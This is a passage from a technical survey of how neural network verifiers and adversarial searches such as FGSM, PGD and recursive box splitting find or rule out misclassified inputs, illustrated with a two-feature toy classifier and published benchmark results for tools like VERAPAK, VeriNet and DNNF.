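If the network classifies the vertex correctly, DRG-BaB uses it to decide which ReLU unit to split into an active and an inactive case. It compares each uncertain unit's true output at the vertex with the straight line that the verifier uses as an upper limit. Suppose one unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and equals 8 at the vertex. The unit outputs 8 and the line gives 9, which is 1 too high. Another unit's input ranges from −4 to 4 and equals 0 at the vertex. It outputs 0 and the line gives 2, which is 2 too high. If both units affect the margin equally, DRG-BaB splits the second, even though its range is narrower.

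The comparison below is with BaBSR, a standard rule that splits the unit expected to improve the bound most. Branches are the parts the verifier divided the query into.

| Network | Mean branches, DRG-BaB | Mean branches, BaBSR | Mean time, DRG-BaB | Mean time, BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 8 | 1,699 | 7.07 s | 9.80 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 52,884 | 33,533 | 30.90 s | 25.18 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 48,757 | 63,474 | 29.37 s | 40.66 s |
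| MNIST ConvBig | 996 | 911 | 9.64 s | 8.53 s |

DRG-BaB was faster on average for two networks and slower for the other two. On the Wide network its median time was lower, at 3.04 seconds against 4.39, so a few hard queries account for its worse average. Replacing the vertex with the centre of the box raised the mean number of branches from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one.

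The vertex is therefore a helpful guide to splitting, at least on some networks. But these figures measure how quickly the verifier finishes, not how often the vertex is adversarial. The main reason to test the vertex is that one extra run takes so little compute.

### A box whose vertices are all safe

The two-feature classifier from the first section defeats all of these methods. Its margin is

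m(x1, x2) = |x1 − 0.35| + 0.5·|x2 + 0.3| − 0.12,

and at the four vertices it comes to:

| Vertex | Margin |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.18 |
| (1, −1) | 0.88 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.88 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.58 |

The classifier is right at every vertex, but the box contains the adversarial rhombus around (0.35, −0.3). This margin is convex, so its highest value in the box is at a vertex, but its lowest can be anywhere. At the centre of the box the margin is 0.38, which is lower than at any vertex.

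A local search starting at (1, 1) would flip x2, reach (1, −1) and stop there. The verifier's bound does no better. To get a linear lower bound, the verifier replaces each ReLU(z) that may switch with α·z, where α is any number from 0 to 1. One common choice sets α to 1 if z can go further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. Here this gives

m(x1, x2) ≥ 0.38 − x1 + 0.5·x2.

The sign rule picks (1, −1), where the bound is −1.12 but the true margin is 0.88.

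Improving the bound makes the suggestion worse. Setting α to 0.5 for all four units gives the best possible bound, −0.12, but makes both weights zero. The bound is then the same everywhere, so it can't help choose where to look. DRG-BaB's rule sets features with zero weight to their lower limit, which gives the point (−1, −1), where the margin is 1.58.

Searching the line between the centre and a vertex can help. RayS measures how far along such a line the classifier's answer changes. In this example, ten evenly spaced points on the line from (0, 0) to (1, −1) include two adversarial points, (0.3, −0.3) and (0.4, −0.4), with margins of −0.07 and −0.02. The lines to the other three vertices miss the rhombus. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the distance between a correctly classified point and a misclassified one, could not start here because the classifier is right at both ends of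 the line.

### When only a vertex can be adversarial

By contrast, every counterexample in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks encode 3-SAT formulas, is a vertex. The networks have two outputs, and a counterexample must make every clause hold and bring the total penalty for values between 0 and 1 to exactly 0, which happens only at a vertex. Finding a counterexample therefore means solving the formula. The single-margin version in the previous section is less strict, so inputs very close to a solution are also adversarial there.

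Without this second condition, the centre of the box would count as a solution to every formula, including those that have none. Every feature there is 0.5, so the three parts of any clause add up to 1.5, which is more than the 1 needed for the clause to count as true. The benchmark's penalty rules out this false solution, but Manino and colleagues point out that the condition Katz and colleagues originally proposed does not, since every value between 0 and 1 satisfies it.

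Flipping a feature now means changing one variable between true and false, and a local search can easily get stuck. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b" and "b or not a" all hold only at (1, 1), where both variables are true. At (0, 0) only the first clause fails, but flipping either variable makes a different clause fail instead, so no single flip reduces the number of failed clauses. The method of Moon and colleagues would find (1, 1) only because it also tests the opposite vertex.

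The boxes have up to 100 variables, so the largest have about 10^30 vertices. Even so, most tools did well on the 50 formulas with a solution. SobolBox, a search tool, has a special mode for inputs that are all 0 or 1. It rounds sampled points to vertices and then improves them by discrete search, and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the plain PGD baseline, found 34 and received 14 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the penalties, but a search can fail on these formulas by stopping just short of a vertex.

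## Following the gradient along the most influential features

Unlike checking vertices, a gradient search can find adversarial inputs in the interior of the box, such as those in the rhombus around (0.35, −0.3). It starts at some input, calculates how fast the margin changes with each feature, and moves the features in the directions that lower the margin. Backpropagation, also used to train networks, calculates all of these rates in one backward pass, so the search does not have to test features one by one.

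### One big step or many small ones

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. In terms of the margin, the rule is

x′ = x − ε·sign(g),

where g is the gradient of the margin at x and ε is the step size. The sign function turns each rate of change into +1, −1 or 0, so every feature that affects the margin moves by the same amount. (The original rule raises the training loss instead of lowering the margin.)

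An FGSM step of half the side length, taken from the centre of a box with equal sides, lands on the vertex that the sign rule gives for a linear margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them, and reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs FGSM produced.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially FGSM repeated with a smaller step, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) points out:

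x_next = clip(x − α·sign(g)).

Here α is the step size, and the search recalculates g at every new point. Clipping moves any feature that has passed a limit back to that limit, which gives the nearest point in the box. This is the "projection" in the name. If the features have very different ranges, α should be a fraction of each feature's range. Otherwise a step that suits one feature may move another all the way from one limit to the other.

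The two-feature classifier shows how much the step size matters. At (0, 0) the margin is 0.38, and its rates of change are −1 along x1 and 0.5 along x2. The search therefore raises x1 and lowers x2.

- **A step of 1**, which is FGSM with the largest step the box allows, lands on (1, −1). The margin there is 0.88, higher than at the start.
- **Steps of 0.5** lead to (0.5, −0.5), where the margin is 0.13. Both rates have now changed sign, so the next step leads back to (0, 0), and the search swings between these two points for ever.
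- **Steps of 0.2** lead to (0.2, −0.2), with a margin of 0.08, and then to (0.4, −0.4), with a margin of −0.02. The second point is adversarial.

One more step of 0.2 would return the search to (0.2, −0.2), where the classifier labels the input correctly. A search should therefore test every point it visits, not just the last.

The usual remedy for a failed run is a restart from a random point in the box. For this classifier we can calculate how often a random start succeeds:

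| Step size | Search from (0, 0) | Random starts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never succeeds | 11.5% |
| 0.2 | succeeds after 2 moves | 70% |
| 0.1 | succeeds after 3 moves | 100% |

The search succeeds from every starting point if the step size s is below 0.16. Each feature ends up alternating between two values that are s apart, one on either side of its best value. The average margin of the two resulting points is 0.75·s − 0.12, which is negative when s is below 0.16, so at least one of them is adversarial. Smaller steps take longer, and with steps of 0.1 the search needs 13 moves from the far corner (−1, 1).

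Restarts also make up for a badly chosen step size. With steps of 0.5, ten random starts have about a 71% chance of finding the rhombus.

This margin has only one valley, so small steps always lead to its lowest point. A real network's margin can have many, and a search may settle in one where the margin stays positive. Restarts may reach other valleys, but PGD can still miss an adversarial input, as in the example from Gowal and colleagues.

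### Ranking features by gradient

PGD moves every feature at once, but a search that tries combinations of values can vary only the most influential ones. A simple estimate of a feature's influence is

|g| × (upper limit − lower limit),

the margin's rate of change times the distance the feature can move. A feature with a rate of 3 and a range of 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with a rate of 0.5 and a range of 2 scores 1. Ranking by the rate alone would put them in the wrong order. In the two-feature classifier, x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 1.

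The estimate assumes a constant rate across the whole range, which is often false. A feature may have a rate of zero at the centre of the box because a ReLU unit is inactive there, but still matter a lot elsewhere. Averaging the scores over several inputs makes such mistakes less likely.

A saliency map ranks features for a search that aims at one particular wrong class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) builds it from the forward derivative, which is the rate of change of every class's score along every feature. Let a be the rate at which the target class's score rises with a feature, and b the sum of the rates for all other classes. The feature's saliency is 0 if a is negative or b is positive, and a·|b| otherwise. Three invented features show the effect:

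| Feature | Rate for target class (a) | Sum for other classes (b) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 |

The attack changes the features with the highest saliency, recalculates the saliency map, and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class or the search reaches its limit on changes. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the map's first condition excludes any feature that lowers the target class's score or raises the combined score of the other classes.

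That condition can reject useful features. Raising feature 2 lifts the target's score by 0.9 per unit. If the correct class accounts for all of the other classes' combined increase of 0.2, the target gains 0.7 on it per unit, but the saliency is still 0. Ranking features by the gradient of the margin is simpler when the goal is to find any misclassified input. A saliency map also covers only one target class, so a full search must try each wrong class in turn.

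### Ranking features from training data

Features can also be ranked without gradients. DLV, the tool in which Huang and colleagues implemented their exhaustive search, picks the values furthest from the average of all values in the same layer. They also tried derivatives, which were less effective in their experiments.

The master's thesis *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks* (Smith, 2020) explains why DLV's rule might work on images. In a photograph of a brown cat on green grass, the pixels that differ most from the average colour probably belong to the cat. The rule makes less sense when features measure different things, such as the price of a house and its number of rooms, because their average is meaningless.

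Smith proposes a ranking based on the training data:

1. Average all training inputs of each class, which gives one typical input per class.
2. Find the wrong class whose typical input is closest to the input under test.
3. Rank the features by how much these two inputs differ.

The method chooses which features to change by ranking how much each one separates an input from its nearest rival class. But the ranking does not use the network, so it cannot reflect weaknesses specific to that network. It also does not fully solve the problem of scale. The features first need a common scale, because house prices in dollars will nearly always differ by more than numbers of rooms.

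To test the ranking, Smith built it into DLV and left the rest of the search unchanged. Both versions ran on the same images and the same machine. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Figures in the first row are averages over 20 images, and those in the other rows are averages over 50. Confidence is how strongly the network favoured the wrong class.

| Images | Features varied | Time to first find, DLV | Time, Smith | Confidence, DLV | Confidence, Smith |
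|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 39 s | 43 s | 34.24% | 51.06% |
| MNIST | 10 | 689 s | 620 s | 44.00% | 63.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 852 s | 694 s | 46.73% | 45.19% |
| GTSRB | 5 | 825 s | 152 s | 48.11% | 54.21% |

The new ranking was faster in three of the four comparisons, but only the gain on traffic signs is large. Smith gives no measure of spread and no count of failed searches, so the differences of 10% either way on MNIST may be due to chance. The distance between the original and adversarial images fell in three comparisons but rose by half on traffic signs, from 4.01 to 6.02. Smith suggests that the search there repeatedly changed a small set of features.

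In the two MNIST rows, going from five features to ten multiplied DLV's average time by almost 18, though the sets of images differed. DLV tries combinations of small changes, and each extra feature multiplies the number of combinations. PGD does not have this problem, because one gradient covers all the features.

### Randomizing the less influential features

From a fixed starting point, changing ε in FGSM only moves the result along a single line, which is a limitation when a search needs many different candidates. Smith's randomized FGSM adds variety by having only the most influential features follow the gradient, while each of the others moves up or down by ε at random. The balance factor is the share of features that follow the gradient. At 1 the method is plain FGSM, and at 0 all the signs are chosen at random.

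If the margin is roughly linear, the random moves cancel out on average, and the expected drop in the margin is ε times the sum of the rates of the features that follow the gradient. When all features are equally influential, a balance factor of 0.5 halves the drop. If a tenth of the features account for 90% of the total rate, a balance factor of 0.1 keeps 90% of the drop. The method adds variety without losing much of the drop only when a few features dominate and the ranking identifies them.

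Part of the inspiration came from R+FGSM, a method that takes a small random step before following the gradient. Smith reports that its inventors, Tramèr and colleagues, found that the gradient at the original input can point in a misleading direction, and that the random step raised error rates on five MNIST classifiers.

Smith compared three rankings inside a program that also splits the box. Each run lasted five minutes on ten threads. The last three columns give the number of adversarial inputs found:

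| Images | Balance factor | Allowed change | Random order | Training-data ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70 | 117 | 1,077 |
| GTSRB | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1,366 | 2,969 | 63,958 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.012 | 12 | 5 | 98,989 |

The gradient ranking was better by a factor of at least nine on every image set. The training-data ranking, which had improved on DLV's rule, did little better than a random order on MNIST and traffic signs, and no better on CIFAR-10. This is fairly strong evidence for ranking by gradient, even though Smith reports only one count per setting. Huang and colleagues' comment that derivatives worked less well does not directly contradict it, because their search mostly changed values in hidden layers rather than input features.

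The table suggests that the success rate on CIFAR-10 depends on which features follow the gradient. When the features were put in a random order, 30% of them still followed the gradient, but the program found only 12 adversarial inputs. This is evidence against Smith's conclusion that small and mostly random changes are likely to fool the CIFAR-10 network.

These counts measure how many adversarial inputs a search can collect for retraining a network, not how often it proves a box unsafe. Smith puts the highest observed success rate for randomized FGSM at about 80%. Some of the failures may have been on safe boxes, where no search could succeed. The program also uses rankings to decide where to split the box, but the gradient worked much less well for that.

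### What a search over few features misses

Restricting a search to influential features can hide every adversarial input. In the two-feature classifier, x1 is the more influential feature. If the search varies only x1 and leaves x2 at 0, the margin becomes

|x1 − 0.35| + 0.5·0.3 − 0.12 = |x1 − 0.35| + 0.03,

which is never below 0.03. The search finds nothing, although the ranking is correct and the box is unsafe. Varying only x2 is worse, with a lowest margin of 0.23.

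Huang and colleagues measured how DLV's success depends on the number of values it may change. They ran it on 500 MNIST images and let it change some of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. DLV found a misclassified image in 52.3% of cases with at most 75 changes, in 79% with at most 150, and in 98% with at most 450, which is about 2% of the layer's values.

The most detailed figures come from *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024), which studied classifiers made of many decision trees rather than neural networks. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds to reach a number, and the ensemble combines these numbers into a prediction. The ensemble's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for ranking features. The researchers instead counted how often each feature had changed in the adversarial inputs found so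 far.

They began with the most frequently changed 5% of features and tested whether this set was large enough. If it wasn't, they tried 10%, 20% and 30%, and finally settled for 40%. They used 100 inputs in each test and aimed for 90% confidence that the reduced search would wrongly rule out an adversarial input in less than 25% of cases. They then attacked up to 10,000 inputs in each experiment, using ten datasets, two types of ensemble and two attacks.

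The reduced set contained 19.1% of the features on average. In 6.4% of searches on average, and 11.8% at worst, the reduced search reported that no adversarial input existed but the full search found one. These percentages are of all searches, so if some inputs had no adversarial input nearby, the share of unsafe boxes missed is higher.

The figures also leave out searches that ran out of time. The reduced search had a limit of only 1 second with the exact attack and 0.1 seconds with the heuristic one, while the full search had a minute. For most combinations of dataset and method, few reduced searches timed out. But with the exact attack on random forests, one of the two types of ensemble, timeouts were far more common than recorded misses on four datasets:

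| Dataset | Reduced search timed out | Reduced search wrongly found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| higgs | 69.6% | 1.4% |
| miniboone | 59.8% | 2.2% |
| prostate | 43.5% | under 1% |
| vehicle | 38.4% | 1.9% |

The low numbers in the last column are therefore not reassuring. On these four datasets, the full search also hit its overall six-hour limit with more than three-quarters of the inputs untried.

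The remedy is to run the reduced search first and the full search only if the first fails or times out. This finds an adversarial input whenever the full search would, and it was still up to about seven times as fast as the full search alone. On a few of the hardest datasets it saved almost no time, because the full search so often had to run as well.

The same order makes sense for neural networks. An adversarial input found by varying a few features is still valid, because the remaining features keep values that the box allows. A failed search over a few features proves nothing about the rest of the box. But we can't assume the 6.4% applies to networks, because their decisions can depend on many more features than those of a small set of trees.

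### Starting from the verifier's failed proof

A failed proof can also supply a starting point for the gradient search. Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describe a verifier called VeriNet that works as follows:

1. Bound propagation gives a linear upper limit on each wrong class's lead over the correct class.
2. For each wrong class, a linear programming solver looks for an input in the box at which this limit would let the wrong class win. If there is no such input for any class, the box is safe.
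3. Otherwise, VeriNet runs the network on each input the solver returns. An input that the network classifies correctly is a spurious solution, which exists only because the bound is loose.
4. From each spurious solution, a gradient search lowers the correct class's lead over that wrong class. It clips the input to the box after every step and tests it. The search stops at a counterexample, after a set number of steps, or when progress becomes too slow.

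If the search fails, VeriNet splits a unit's input range in two and repeats the process in each part. The tighter bounds produce new solutions, which become new starting points.

DRG-BaB, from the previous section, tests the vertex suggested by the bound but does not search from it. In the two-feature classifier, that vertex, (1, −1), is not adversarial, but a search starting there reaches the adversarial input (0.4, −0.4) in three steps. Each step changes both features by 0.2, passing through (0.8, −0.8) and (0.6, −0.6).

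Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with an earlier verifier, Neurify, on three MNIST networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLU units. Of 1,344 boxes, 810 were safe and 453 unsafe, and both tools timed out after an hour on the other 81. VeriNet took less than a second to find a counterexample in each unsafe box, while Neurify timed out on several. VeriNet had to split for only one of the 453, so nearly all of the gain on unsafe boxes came from the gradient search.

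The total speed-up on unsafe boxes was 4,068-fold, but this counts each Neurify timeout as a full hour, so a few boxes account for most of it. Some of the 81 undecided boxes may also be unsafe. On a larger convolutional network, with the largest allowed change, VeriNet found counterexamples for 19 of 50 images and Neurify for 12. VeriNet left the other 31 undecided.

The experiments did not include the same gradient search from the centre of the box or from random points, so they do not show how much the starting point contributed. If the verifier has already computed the solver's solution, starting there needs no extra computation, so it is a sensible first start, with random restarts to follow.

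### Turning other properties into classification

FGSM and PGD look for misclassified inputs, but many safety properties concern outputs that are not classes. DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, takes a 200-by-200-pixel greyscale image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. One property requires the steering angle to be between −5 and 5 degrees if the probability of collision is at most 0.1.

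Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, present a tool, DNNF, that rewrites such a property so that standard attacks apply. It first writes down what a violation would look like. Here the drone must consider a collision unlikely and steer too far to the left or too far to the right, which gives two separate problems. For each problem, DNNF adds layers at both ends of the network:

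- The layer at the front stretches a box in which every feature runs from 0 to 1 to fit the original box, so an attack always works with the same limits.
- The layers at the end contain one ReLU unit for each condition of the violation. The unit outputs 0 if the condition holds, and otherwise the amount by which it fails.

The sum of these units is the score of the class "no violation", and the other class always scores 0. If P is the probability of collision and S the steering angle, the margin for steering too far in the positive direction is

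ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S),

apart from a tiny correction that excludes an angle of exactly 5 degrees. At P = 0.3 and S = 2 it is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. The gradient shows an attack how to change the image so that P falls and S rises. Once P is below 0.1, the first term is flat and only the steering angle still matters.

This margin cannot be negative, so DNNF counts a tie as a violation. An attack doesn't have to hit a single point exactly because, unlike in the 3-SAT networks, a range of outputs brings the sum to 0, such as any probability below 0.1 with any angle above 5 degrees.

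DNNF can handle any property made up of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", but the current version requires the input region to consist of boxes. It can also compare two networks, for example to check that a compressed copy gives the same answers as the original.

Shriver and colleagues ran five attacks and a fuzzer, a program that tries random changes, against four verifiers, with a limit of one hour per property. PGD restarted from random points until it succeeded or ran out of time. The other four attacks use no random start, so each ran once. On 100 properties of two self-driving networks, the attacks together found 82 violations. The verifiers found 33, all of which the attacks also found. PGD found 73 and a single step of FGSM found 69, so on these networks PGD's extra steps and restarts added little.

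On DroNet the difference was much larger. PGD and a similar multi-step attack found violations of all ten properties, while many of the other methods struggled. The four verifiers could not run on DroNet because they did not support its architecture. They date from 2017 or 2018, so current verifiers would probably narrow the gap.

The best search depended on the number of features. On the five-feature aircraft networks, the fuzzer found more violations than any of the attacks, but it found none on the self-driving networks, which have 30,000 features.

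## Splitting the region recursively

When a gradient search fails, the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample. The next step is to split the box into sub-boxes. The search then gets new starting points, in regions with fewer local minima to get stuck in, and can skip any sub-box that the verifier proves safe.

### The loop

The search keeps a list of undecided sub-boxes, which at first contains only the whole box. It then repeats four steps:

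1. Take a sub-box from the list. If the list is empty, stop, because the whole box is safe.
2. Run the classifier on a few points in the sub-box, such as its centre, its vertices or the points along a short gradient search. If the classifier gets one wrong, stop and report it.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the sub-box. If the bound is positive, discard the sub-box.
4. Otherwise, cut the sub-box in two and put both halves on the list.

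An adversarial input in any sub-box is also an adversarial input in the whole box. Since the sub-boxes cover the whole box, the whole box is safe if every sub-box is. Concluding that it is safe requires correct bounds, so step 3 can't rely on bounds from a verifier suspected of errors.

According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN usually makes two quick attempts before entering this loop. It runs PGD on the whole box, then a single pass of bound propagation, and starts splitting only if neither gives an answer. It then repeats the search inside the sub-boxes, where counterexamples may be easier to find. Sub-boxes don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

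### Five cuts on the two-feature classifier

The two-feature classifier, whose margin is |x1 − 0.35| + 0.5·|x2 + 0.3| − 0.12, illustrates the loop. To keep the run short, the search tests only the centre of each sub-box and uses interval bounds. It halves the longest side, choosing x1 in a tie, and always processes the sub-box with the lowest bound next. The centre of the whole box has a margin of 0.38 and its lower bound is −0.12, so the search has to split the box.

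| Cut | Where | Proved safe (bound) | Not proved safe (margin at centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = 0 | [−1, 0] × [−1, 1] (0.23) | [0, 1] × [−1, 1] (0.18) |
| 2 | x2 = 0 | [0, 1] × [0, 1] (0.03) | [0, 1] × [−1, 0] (0.13) |
| 3 | x1 = 0.5 | [0.5, 1] × [−1, 0] (0.03) | [0, 0.5] × [−1, 0] (0.08) |
| 4 | x2 = −0.5 | none | [0, 0.5] × [−1, −0.5] (0.205) and [0, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0] (0.005) |
| 5 | x1 = 0.25 | none | [0, 0.25] × [−0.5, 0] (0.13) and [0.25, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0] (−0.07) |

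The fifth cut produces a sub-box whose centre, (0.375, −0.25), has a margin of −0.07, so it is adversarial and the search ends. By then the verifier has proved three other sub-boxes safe, with a total area of 3.5 out of the original box's 4.

The fourth cut is the only one where the order of opening the halves matters. Neither half is safe, because the lower tip of the adversarial rhombus reaches just below x2 = −0.5. The lower half has a bound of −0.02 and the upper half −0.12, so the search opens the upper half. If it had opened the lower half first and then returned to the upper one, it would have needed six cuts.

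Unlike PGD, this search always finds the rhombus eventually. Some sub-box always contains the rhombus's midpoint, (0.35, −0.3). Once both sides of that sub-box are shorter than 0.16, its centre must be adversarial too. Four halvings of each side bring the sides down to 0.125, so eight cuts in a row are always enough. The same argument works for any adversarial region that contains a box, however small.

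Recursive splitting becomes harder as the number of features grows. Halving every side four times produces 2^(4d) sub-boxes for d features, which is 256 for the toy classifier, about a million for the five-feature aircraft networks, and about 10^36 for the 30 features of a safeNLP sentence. Proofs remove many of these sub-boxes early, as they did here, but images have so many features that halving every side even once is impractical.

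### VERAPAK

VERAPAK, a program developed at Utah State University, builds the loop from three interchangeable parts, which Davis and colleagues call engines:

- The verification engine tries to prove a sub-box safe, and can be an existing verifier. It returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the network classifies every input in the sub-box correctly and 0 means that it gets every one wrong. Anything in between counts as unknown. The engine can also return a counterexample.
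- The falsification engine proposes a limited number of candidate points, using attacks such as FGSM, PGD or the saliency-map attack.
- The partitioning engine cuts sub-boxes into smaller ones.

VERAPAK aims to divide the whole box into safe and unsafe parts, so it continues after finding a counterexample. When it takes a sub-box from the list, it first checks whether the sub-box contains a known counterexample. If so, the partitioning engine cuts the sub-box and isolates the counterexample in one of the pieces. That piece goes to the verification engine, and the others go back on the list, since they may well be safe.

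On the toy classifier, suppose VERAPAK divides each side of the last sub-box, [0.25, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0], into three equal parts. The counterexample (0.375, −0.25) then lies in the middle piece, which has a ninth of the area, and VERAPAK returns the other eight pieces to the list.

VERAPAK sends a sub-box with no known counterexample straight to the verification engine. If the result is unknown, or the sub-box is too large to process, the partitioning engine splits it. The falsification engine then searches each piece before it joins the list. The basic loop instead searches before attempting a proof.

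The partitioning engine can cut several features at once. If it cuts M features into d equal parts each, it creates

d^M

sub-boxes. Davis and colleagues illustrate this with a box of 10 by 8 and d = 4. The engine first cuts the longer side into four strips of width 2.5, then cuts each strip into four, which gives 16 pieces of 2.5 by 2. Halving 10 features at once gives 1,024 pieces, and halving 30 gives about a billion.

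Cutting one feature at a time usually takes fewer proofs than cutting several at once. In the toy run, the verifier discarded the whole left half with one proof after the first cut. Halving both features at once would have divided that half into two quarters, each needing its own proof.

### What the proof of VERAPAK covers

A mistake in the partitioning engine could lose a piece of the box without anyone noticing, and that piece might contain the only adversarial input. In November 2026, Davis and colleagues published a proof that the engine's algorithm does not lose any pieces. They modelled the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved three properties.

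The first is that the main loop always ends. In the worst case, the other two engines never reach an answer and VERAPAK keeps cutting. But a computer can't cut for ever, because the smallest positive 32-bit number is 2^−149. A side of length W can therefore be cut into d parts at most

K = ⌈log_d(W / 2^−149)⌉

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N features, no chain of successive cuts is longer than N × K. The other two properties are that the pieces exactly fill the sub-box they came from, and that they overlap only at their edges.

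The guarantee that the splitting ends has little practical value. For the toy classifier with halving, K is 150 and a chain can have 300 cuts, which allows up to 2^300 sub-boxes, or about 2 × 10^90. Only a time limit can ensure that the splitting stops within a reasonable time.

The proof also assumes, without proving it, that the other two engines follow their rules. If the verification engine has a bug like the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA, VERAPAK can still certify an unsafe box. The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK's Python code rounds. The model also assumes that NumPy, the Python library VERAPAK uses to sort features by width, sorts correctly.

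To check the Python code, Davis and colleagues generated 100,000 random boxes for each function, tested the same properties on the results, and found no violations. The tests allow a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 for rounding, so they could miss an extremely thin gap between two pieces. Such a gap is unlikely to contain the only adversarial input, but the proof does not rule one out in the actual program.

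### Choosing the feature to cut

VERAPAK typically cuts the longest side first. Smith used an earlier program from the same university, with almost the same loop, to compare this rule with three others: a random order, a ranking by gradient, and Smith's own ranking from the training data. Each run lasted five minutes and allowed every feature to change by up to 0.4. The program searched inside the sub-boxes with randomized FGSM, which is guided by the gradient.

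| Order of cutting | Found, MNIST | Found, GTSRB | Found, CIFAR-10 | Undecided sub-boxes left, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest side | 12,160 | 113,822 | 251,722 | 41,502 |
| Random | 481 | 98,568 | 223,105 | 87,823 |
| Gradient | 20 | 932 | 7,394 | 842 |
| Training data | 16 | 3,623 | 7,145 | 474 |

Cutting the longest side found the most adversarial inputs on every image set, and at least 31 times as many as either of the two rankings by influence. This is surprising because the gradient was by far the best guide for the attack itself. Smith attributes the difference to both rankings repeatedly choosing the same features. Digital images allow only certain pixel values, and once a side is shorter than the gap between two values, randomized FGSM tends to land outside the sub-box. The program then falls back on random points, which rarely succeed. With these two rankings, it found adversarial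 inputs only in the first few seconds.

A small number of undecided sub-boxes, which Smith treats as a good sign, can also mean that the program achieved little, because every cut adds sub-boxes. On MNIST, the two rankings left far fewer undecided sub-boxes than the longest-side rule did, but they also found almost nothing.

The experiment also gives almost no evidence about which cuts help a verifier. Smith's program proves a sub-box safe by testing every valid input in it, and attempts this only if the sub-box contains at most about 10,000 of them. Even if each free pixel had just two possible values, 14 free pixels would be too many. The runs on images therefore tested almost purely search, and specifically how many adversarial inputs it collects. They did not test how well it does on a box where such inputs are rare.

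### Using the bound to choose

A verifier's failed proof gives a more direct indication of where to cut. The rule that Li and colleagues call smart branching takes each feature's weight w in the linear lower bound and cuts the feature with the highest

|w| × (upper limit − lower limit).

Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.1 and a range of 2, and another has a weight of 3 and a range of 1. The longest-side rule cuts the first feature, while smart branching cuts the second because its score is 3 and the first feature's is 0.2. ReCIPH, a heuristic that Durand and colleagues published in 2022, similarly ranks features by the size of their coefficients in the linear bound.

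Smart branching is less likely than Smith's gradient ranking to keep splitting the same few features. Smith ranked features by gradient alone, while smart branching's score also includes each feature's range, so each split halves a feature's score if its weight stays the same. A feature with eight times the weight of another gets about three extra splits before their scores are similar.

Li and colleagues often prefer smart branching to cutting the longest side, but warn that smart branching does not always improve the bound. For example, if the margin is exactly linear in some feature, the verifier already computes that feature's effect exactly, so cutting along it leaves the bound unchanged in the half that contains the worst value. On the toy classifier, the two rules make different cuts, but both reach (0.375, −0.25) on the fifth cut if smart branching also chooses x1 when the scores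 are equal.

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, propose a rule based on how loosely the verifier encloses the outputs. Their verifier represents a set of possible outputs as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. One of their examples has two outputs:

- y1 = 1 + 0.5·β1 − 0.5·β2
- y2 = 0.25 + 0.25·β1 + 0.25·β2 + 0.25·β3

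The factors β1 and β2 give the positions of the two features within their ranges, and β3 covers the error from approximating a ReLU. The size of the set is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, here about 0.83. In this example, it is better to split the first feature's range, because halving it would reduce the size to about 0.67 if nothing else changed, while removing the ReLU error entirely would reduce the size only to 0.79.

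The actual rule, called the enclosure gradient, uses derivatives instead of trying each change. It multiplies a feature's half-width by the rate at which the size of the output set grows with that half-width. It scores the approximation error of each ReLU unit in the same way, then splits the feature or unit with the highest score. Koller and colleagues compared it with a rule based on the network's ordinary gradient at the centre:

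| Problems and rule | Proved safe | Counterexamples | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ordinary gradient | 136 | 47 | 8,580.5 | 1.8 s |
| Aircraft, enclosure gradient | 138 | 47 | 620.3 | 0.8 s |
| safeNLP, ordinary gradient | 297 | 647 | 6,334.1 | 0.4 s |
| safeNLP, enclosure gradient | 311 | 652 | 1,478.1 | 0.3 s |

The means cover only the problems that both rules solved. On the aircraft networks, the enclosure gradient needed about a fourteenth as many subproblems as the other rule but still took about half the time. Most of the newly solved problems ended in proofs. The number of counterexamples stayed at 47 for the aircraft networks and rose by less than 1% for safeNLP, so the choice between these two rules matters much less for finding adversarial inputs than one would expect from the subproblem counts.

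### Trimming a sub-box without cutting it

The same verifier has another technique that does find more counterexamples. A failed proof often rules out part of a sub-box, and the verifier can remove that part before splitting the rest.

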